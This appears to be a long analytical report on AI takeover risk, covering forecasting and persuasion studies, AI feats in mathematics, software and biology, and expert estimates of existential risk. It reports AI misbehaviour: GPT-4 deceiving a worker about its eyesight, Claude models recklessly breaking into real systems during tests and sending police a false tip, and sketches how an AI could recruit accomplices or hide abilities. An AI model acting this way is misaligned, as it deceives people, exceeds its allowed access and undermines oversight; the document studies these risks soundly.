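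Narayanan and Kapoor propose to stop AI's capability from turning into power, an approach that does not depend on where the limit is. In their essay, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires. Alexander and his colleagues think such controls are valuable while AIs are near human level but would fail against a far more capable adversary. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can, and that an AI with that ability would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagree, mainly about how soon it will arrive and how capable AI can become.

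### What forecasting scores can show

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

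A forecaster can reduce only the part of the Brier score that comes from misjudging the probability. For an event with a 30% chance, someone who says 40% expects a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 30%, expects 0.21. When luck matters a lot, a perfect forecaster may score only slightly better than a good one.

But *q* depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better research would split those 30% events into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance and the other with 50%. Someone who could tell the groups apart would expect an average score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, so part of the 0.21 that seemed irreducible was due to ignorance. We therefore can't tell from a forecaster's score how much improvement is still possible. We can only find out by seeing whether anyone does better.

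### AI catches up with the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how well people and AI systems predict future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The gap later shrank to 0.017, equal to about a year's progress, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

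AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models.

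ForecastBench now scores forecasts from 0 to 100, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, according to the research group Epoch AI. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, from the company Lightning Rod, reports that in July the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall with 69.3, while the company's own system ranked fourth with 67.7. Some questions ask about statistics such as share prices, where a machine's ability to look up a lot of data helps. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more often call for judgement about something new. On the prediction-market questions, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters.

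*The copier line* analyzes more than 420,000 of these market forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, which combines the knowledge of many bettors, and someone who merely copied it would score 70.9. In August the superforecasters scored 4.7 points more than that and Cassi 5.7 more. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the copied price, so most AI systems would have done better to copy it. None did significantly better after a statistical correction for testing so many entries.

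Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a more serious problem. Superforecasters made predictions for ForecastBench only once, in 2024, and the benchmark has compared later AI systems with a statistical projection from that round. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the projection gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

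The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of leading bots in these contests. A score of 0 means the bots matched the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
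|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, ten trained professionals working as a team led a team of the ten best bots by a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. This matchup is close to the one in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Individually, people still held the top four places. A year earlier, the bots had been far behind.

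AI systems have done slightly better against a wider field. In September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, but the results of 2026 persuaded some doubters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that they are now close.

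The prediction has narrowly survived, because AI matches trained people at forecasting but does not yet meaningfully outperform them. The scores also fit what the AI Futures Project expects, since a system that will surpass the best people must first match them. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether the bots were still gaining. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander calls forecasting a great test case and says he has never found a decisive refutation of the prediction. He thinks that if AI levels off near the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least for a while, and that if it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

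All these contests cover only some kinds of question, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists others on which nobody has shown that AI does as well. A planner needs to know what would happen if it took a certain step. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions, the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Forecasts over decades are even harder to check. Alexander also says that the best people and systems have underestimated AI's progress every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026, which gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

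### What equal accuracy is worth

An AI that forecasts only as well as the best people can still gain a lot from forecasting. A prediction from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander got one from an AI system in five minutes for $8. At those prices, a planner could buy 1,250 AI forecasts for the price of one human forecast, and use them to check every step of a plan and every alternative before choosing.

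Small advantages can also accumulate. One developer's AI turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. About 224 consecutive gains of 5%, or roughly one a day, would produce the same 55,000-fold increase, so no single bet had to be brilliant. The system could search hundreds of markets a week for slightly wrong prices, which a person with the same judgement would not have had time to do.

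Alexander asked the developer whether he could do it again and reach $200 billion, and the developer said no. His AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and similar systems had started to compete for the rest. Profits from a small advantage stop growing when there are no more mistakes to exploit. His success is strong evidence that an AI could raise enough money to rent computers and hire people, but much weaker evidence that it could outgrow the rest of the economy by trading.

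People can buy the same forecasts, and a government could use them to spot preparations for a coup or a cyber attack. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, says he treats its system as another professional whose opinion improves his own. Forecasts help whichever side acts on them. If AI keeps improving, Alexander expects well-run businesses to act on its forecasts. He is more pessimistic about the public and the politicians they elect, because people already ignore good advice that they could get from a chatbot in a moment. He noticed the same tendency in himself. When two AI systems put the chances of a treaty his own movement was working for at 1% and 2.2%, he decided that such questions were probably outside their competence.

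### Changing what people say they believe

Chaos might limit persuasion as well as prediction. AI Impacts imagines a superintelligence that builds an exact simulation of someone's brain, tries thousands of messages on it and sends the one that works. Groups of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second, so the simulated person would soon stop matching the real one. The AI would then have to rely on general rules about how people react, as human persuaders do. To estimate the limit of persuasion, AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, and thinks the limit may not be much higher.

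Advertisers and confidence tricksters influence people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts itself notes that people might be controllable even if they aren't predictable. In conversation, a persuader who sees one argument fail can try another, much as constant corrections keep a pendulum upright. By the same reasoning, the influence may fade when the conversation stops. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested that a few days in the countryside might be enough to clear someone's mind.

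In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. A conversation changed people's opinions 41 to 52% more than a written message from the same model did, and 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

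The models seem to have persuaded people by supplying a lot of information, not through any special insight into the human mind. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the right instructions increased it by up to 27%, while adapting the argument to the individual added little. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

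Elections are harder to influence, because voters already have firm opinions about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI argue for a candidate before elections in three countries. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is small but several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points.

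### Getting people to do something costly

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to persuasion tests is that people risk nothing by agreeing with a chatbot in a survey. They discuss a study in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In other tests, the AI tried to get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Neither shows that an AI could talk a technician into releasing a dangerous virus. The British and American results have the same limitation, since a person who moves four points towards a candidate may still vote as before.

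*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment that paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed the AI's suggestion 68% of the time and the human's 60%. When pushing wrong answers, the AI lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders did.

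Those people lost money because they believed the AI, so it was better than its human competitors at getting people to act against their own interest. But the human competitors were ordinary participants, and the prediction is about trained persuaders. The stakes were also tiny, and someone unsure of a quiz answer has little reason to resist persuasion. The result therefore counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. All three experiments used models now well behind the best, so the results are a better guide to the minimum AI can do than to the maximum.

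An AI seeking control would not need to persuade everybody. Suppose it secretly asks 10,000 people for help with something illegal. If one in a thousand agrees and one in a hundred goes to the police, it gets ten accomplices and is reported to the police a hundred times. To recruit people safely, it would have to choose them well or hide what the work is for, and being slightly more convincing than a human recruiter would not be enough.

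An AI could also get around limits on persuasion by making offers that are in people's interest. The prediction about persuasion covers only acts against self-interest, and much of the cooperation in earlier takeovers did not go against the helpers' interests. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to defeat an old enemy, and soldiers in a coup often join the side they expect to win. An AI with money could pay a courier, a programmer or a laboratory the normal price for ordinary work without having to persuade them.

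## Trials and observed systems: what AI has achieved in thought and in the world

A system could be good at forecasting and persuasion, which are only parts of a plan, without ever finishing a project. In 2026, though, AI systems completed whole projects, including some that people had failed to complete for more than a century. The most impressive were in mathematics and software, where a machine can do almost all the work by thinking and can quickly check the result. AI has done less well in laboratories, in business and in work where a good result is hard to define. A plan for seizing power would involve both kinds of work, so it matters whether this difference will last.

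### Proofs that people had not found

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule, now called the Riemann hypothesis, for where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians tried for 167 years to prove the hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is far too long for a person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step.

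The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had run the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not just a similar one, and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

The speed surprised almost everyone. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents and produced a related result, but Scientific American judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected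 to see even that in his lifetime. The full proof came six weeks later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date.

The proof shows that a mind could solve a problem humans had failed to solve for 167 years, but it doesn't show that no person could have solved it. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already drafted a 900-page proof without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, Claude's advantage on this problem was mostly speed. If it is wrong, the Riemann hypothesis may be a real case of Grace's exception, a problem too hard for any number of human mathematicians working together.

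Claude also had an exceptional partner in Alpöge, who had won the prize for America's top young mathematician and steered the project towards a promising approach. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he published before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medallist, said no human yet fully understands the proof.

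In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane, and human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026). By November, one of the best mathematicians was struggling to keep up with AI, though he could trust its result because Lean had checked it. Nobody has an equivalent of Lean for business strategies or military plans, so a supervisor who can't follow an AI's reasoning about them has to trust the AI or wait to see what happens.

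OpenAI released 706 significant results in October, according to Williams. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a huge class of problems that nearly all experts believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

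In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, so the model had done more than apply known methods quickly. The theorem also implies that no AI, however intelligent, can have a fast method that guarantees 90% on every network, if those problems are as hard as experts think. But an AI might do much better than 90% on most of the networks it actually encounters, because the limit applies only to the guarantee.

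### Codes that take longer to replace than to weaken

A mathematical discovery can sometimes give access to other people's computers. The codes that protect the internet depend on problems that seem too hard to solve, and people trust these codes largely because experts have tried and failed to break them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of these codes while testing unreleased models. The companies, which had reported the weaknesses to the American government, said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

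Neither company has said which codes are involved or how it found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how large an advance this was. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a code that banks use widely. Still, human experts' failure to break a code is now weaker evidence that it is safe. Two companies made these discoveries separately, which suggests a third could make them too.

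Replacing a code takes much longer than learning that it is weak. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three American cybersecurity bodies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once. In advice summarised in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency warns that some equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners should plan to replace hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch their own systems several years from now, but they now expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

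Slow physical work therefore doesn't always favour the human side. Suppose a hostile AI finds a weakness, defenders find it six months later, and they then need a year to replace their equipment. The attacker has 18 months to use it. If the defenders had an AI that searched ten times as fast, they would find the weakness in 18 days but would still be exposed for more than a year. An attacker that can already reach a system over a network can act without waiting for physical work. But the access it gains to information and machines may be a long way from control of a government.

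### Eleven days instead of a year

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that required a lot of work but no major discovery. Bun, a tool for running and building software, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, had Claude translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The project took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

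This is close to what Karnofsky imagined, with many copies that need not be cleverer than a good engineer. They finished about 33 times as fast as Sumner's human team would have, because the work divided neatly into 1,448 files. People knew how to do the rewrite but lacked the time and money. Sumner writes that his company would never have spent a year on it.

The copies also depended on work that people had already done. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the first translation took about two days. None of the new code worked at that point, and much of the remaining time went into making it pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. From the results, the copies could see what was still wrong and Sumner could see when they had finished. The tests still missed 19 known errors, which his team has since fixed.

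Sumner's account also suggests that copies sharing a goal can still get in each other's way, at least until someone organises them. About two minutes after he first set them to work on all the files, they were overwriting one another's unfinished changes, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Sumner also found a partial remedy for shared blind spots. He gave other copies only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs that the copies writing the code had missed.

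### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether an AI's knowledge helps people do physical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models without their usual safety filters. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

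The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Almost nobody completed all three.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both the participants and how much AI would help. AI did seem to help with growing cells, where its users succeeded about six days sooner, though the difference in that task was statistically significant only among regular attenders. AI users also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers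 tracked.

The trial had only nine complete successes, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold improvement from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a doubling.

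The participants struggled for more than one reason. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. But in the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models ordered materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to order the right ones. The models' errors were failures of thinking, and better models could correct them without participants gaining any manual skill.

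The trial leaves out some of what an AI seeking power could do, since such an AI might hire trained biologists instead of instructing beginners. It also leaves out some obstacles, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

### Freelance jobs, research reports and a small shop

Much paid computer work has no automatic check like Lean or Bun's tests. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

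That is a large improvement, but two in five is still a poor success rate for a plan with many steps. If a plan needed ten such projects and the agent had one attempt at each, it would succeed about once in 7,000 tries (0.413¹⁰). If the agent could tell when it had failed and had three independent attempts at each project, its success rate per project would rise to 1 − 0.587³, or about 80%, and the whole plan would succeed about one time in ten. The ability to recognise failure therefore matters a great deal. The gain would be smaller in practice, because an agent that fails a project once may well fail it again for the same reason.

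Epoch AI's results from November 2026 suggest that AI models are poor at recognising failure. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two versions of Claude reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although their scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks are almost the same. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

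None of Epoch's tasks required hands, so a lack of robots cannot explain these results. The models also preferred their own work, and because people can predict the direction of that error, it shows that the models are not epistemically efficient. An AI with this weakness would probably overrate its plan for taking power. But Epoch's standard is high, and many people who have seized governments would not have met it either.

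An AI running a business also has to deal with customers who want something from it. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude searched for suppliers, set prices and asked people to restock the shelves. It found some unusual products that customers requested, but it also sold goods for less than they cost, gave discounts to people who talked it into them, and lost money. Its mistakes were in judgement and bargaining, while the physical work went fairly smoothly because people did it. The model is now several generations old, so the experiment is a poor guide to what AI can currently do.

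Finding people to help may be one of the easier parts of an AI takeover. In 2023 OpenAI reported a test, which researchers had set up and assisted, in which its model GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker from an online marketplace to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. One small favour is much less than a loyal workforce, but getting it did not require a robot or an especially capable model.

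### Tests that reached real systems

Some AI systems have gained access that nobody meant to give them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

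These incidents show that current models can gain access to other people's computers, one means of acting in the world, without money, legal standing or human helpers. The models were carrying out tasks people had given them and did not try to gain lasting control, so the incidents are not evidence of a plan for takeover. They fit Christiano's view that the danger begins well before an AI is efficient.

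They also provide evidence about how quickly people notice unintended actions. In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. A model that wanted to remain undetected could do a lot in that time. Once Anthropic knew, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which shows that developers can still take away a model's means of acting when they decide to.

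### A lasting bottleneck or a closing lag

The speed and reliability of feedback explain AI's successes and failures better than the distinction between thought and action does. AI has failed at some tasks that are entirely thought, such as picking out the key finding in Epoch's research, and has succeeded at some actions, such as entering a computer system. Lean quickly rejects a false proof, and Bun's tests expose a broken program, so an AI can make thousands of mistakes and keep trying. By contrast, a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and a shop may lose money for weeks before its manager sees why.

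Several results suggest that AI is catching up where feedback is poor. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects is the strongest evidence, because the projects come from many kinds of work and judges compare the results with those of professionals. Some of the trouble in Hong and colleagues' trial came from wrong answers, which newer models should give less often. According to Axios, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown argued that much of science is engineering plus mathematics, and expected that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields". Brown has a commercial interest in this forecast because his company sells these models, but people who predicted slow progress in mathematics in 2026 were badly wrong.

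The case for a lasting bottleneck is strongest where the delay doesn't come from anyone's mistakes. Cells still need days to grow, and a government replacing equipment still has to buy and install it. Williams raises the separate possibility that the ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks, so AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Epoch results give this some support, although the progress on freelance work counts against it.

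The gap seems to be closing quickly for work that a person can do at a computer, but it looks more durable for physical work. An AI trying to take power would therefore probably reach human level at research, hacking, fundraising and administration well before it could operate without human workers.

Repeating the biology trial with models from late 2026 would help show how much of the difficulty of the physical work comes from a lack of good advice. If many more AI users completed the core tasks, the 2025 models' wrong answers were probably the main obstacle. If AI users chose the right materials almost every time but still failed as often as before, the obstacle would be practical skill or the time it takes to acquire it.

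## Expert judgement: how much the dispute changes estimates of existential risk

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe run from about one in a thousand to more than nine in ten. Someone who gives a low estimate may doubt that AI could take over, or may think that it won't try to, that people will stop it, or that the danger is centuries away. To see how much the dispute about ability matters, we have to separate the judgements behind each estimate.

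### What a 90% estimate requires

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The essay makes four main claims: AI will not stop improving at the human level; a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because long, difficult projects require it; developers don't know how to give it the goals they intend; and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be motivated and able to destroy us. If the conclusion needs all four claims, it can't be more likely than any one of them. If each claim is equally likely given the ones before it, each would have to be about 97% likely for the conclusion to be 90%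 likely. Even moderate doubt about whether a superintelligence could win is therefore incompatible with MIRI's estimate.

To support the claim about ability, MIRI describes, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which would give them almost 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are so expensive. It also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and prepare several takeover plans at once.

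This speed is at least a hundred times what Amodei expects, but the difference matters less than its size suggests. By the earlier formula, if a tenth of a project is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed raises the whole project's speed-up only from 9.2 to about 10. MIRI's case depends much more on how much of the waiting a clever planner could eliminate, and nobody has measured that for the projects a takeover would need.

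MIRI also writes that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. That is roughly true of Go, but chess computers took decades to cross the human range. One critic of the essay argued that how long AI stays near human level changes the whole analysis. If AIs about as good as people exist for three years before vastly superhuman ones, people can study them and use them for safety work. The critic thought that such a period would make takeover about a third as likely.

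A defender of the essay replied by comparing the situation to a city that raises a dragon. The citizens can learn a lot while the dragon is small, but once it can burn down the city, what they have learned has to work the first time. They would still face that first test if they had ten years to prepare instead of a day. The critic agreed that there would be such a test, but not that people would probably fail it, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The dragon comparison is most worrying if an AI behaves well only because it is still too weak to win, since tests on the weak version would then reveal little about the strong one.

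Grace examined many of the same claims and came to a milder conclusion. She thinks enough of the open questions might turn out badly to make existential risk a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Some of her doubts concern AIs' goals rather than their abilities. She argues that people's values differ, so an AI whose goals were slightly off might be no worse in charge than another person. She also expects employers to avoid giving important work to AIs whose goals they can't check, even when the AIs are as capable as people, which would slow any gradual rise to power.

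### Where Carlsmith and the superforecasters part

Other estimates are published with the reasoning behind them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument into six steps, all of which had to happen by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed his report and gave their own figures.

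| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AIs that plan and understand power, at a bearable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some AIs seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
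| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%, but a year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2%, although their overall estimate was 1%. Each of a group's figures summarises a range of opinions, so its answers to separate questions need not multiply to its answer to the combined question.

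The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They expected capable AI sooner and thought it would be harder to make safe. The largest difference is in the fifth step, where his probability of 40% is eight times their 5%. Using their figure would lower his total from 5% to 0.6%. Their estimates for the fourth and sixth steps each differ from his by a factor of about two and a half.

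This suggests that doubts about takeover explain more of the gap than doubts about AI progress do. But the fifth step depends on more than an AI's abilities. It assumes AIs have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, so a forecaster might choose 5% because they are confident that people would react or that other AIs would get in the way, and still think that an unopposed AI could take control.

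The form of the question matters too. When the same superforecasters considered the danger as a whole, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than twice their figure for Carlsmith's argument. The later deadline could explain the difference, or people may underestimate the probability of a conclusion that depends on many steps, because slightly too much doubt at each step compounds. The superforecasters' written arguments barely changed Carlsmith's mind, and he was also unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

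### Whether AI could kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to refute it by working through three known dangers: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

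*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering. It concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. It couldn't rule out extinction through the other two, but found that this would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, win human help while staying hidden for long enough, and keep running after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks that an AI that couldn't meet all four conditions would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that met them, perhaps unintentionally.

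The study counts an attempt to cause human extinction as a failure if a few thousand people survive, because they could eventually repopulate the Earth. That is a much stricter test than takeover, which doesn't require anyone to die. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the order of events matters. An AI that had already taken control could take its time, and people who had lost control would struggle to protect themselves. Being spread across a large planet protects people well against a sudden attack, but much less against an AI that is in control and has unlimited time.

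So RAND's result lowers the estimated chance of quick extinction but provides little evidence about takeover. However, its last two requirements also apply to takeover, which would need human help or a way to do without it. The laboratory and robot evidence suggests that AIs will need people for some time. The study covered only known dangers, so it can't show what a better planner might think of.

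### What the panels disagree about

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that began in April 2023 to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about the risk. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks arguing with eleven people who were worried about AI. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours each, and the worried group 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

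The participants could summarise one another's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether capable AI is coming doesn't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The institute names four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will be far beyond people at everything that matters, how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

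Ability was therefore a main source of disagreement among several, and the institute doesn't say how much of the gap each one explains. The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. These estimates are much closer than the two groups' figures of 0.12% and 20%.

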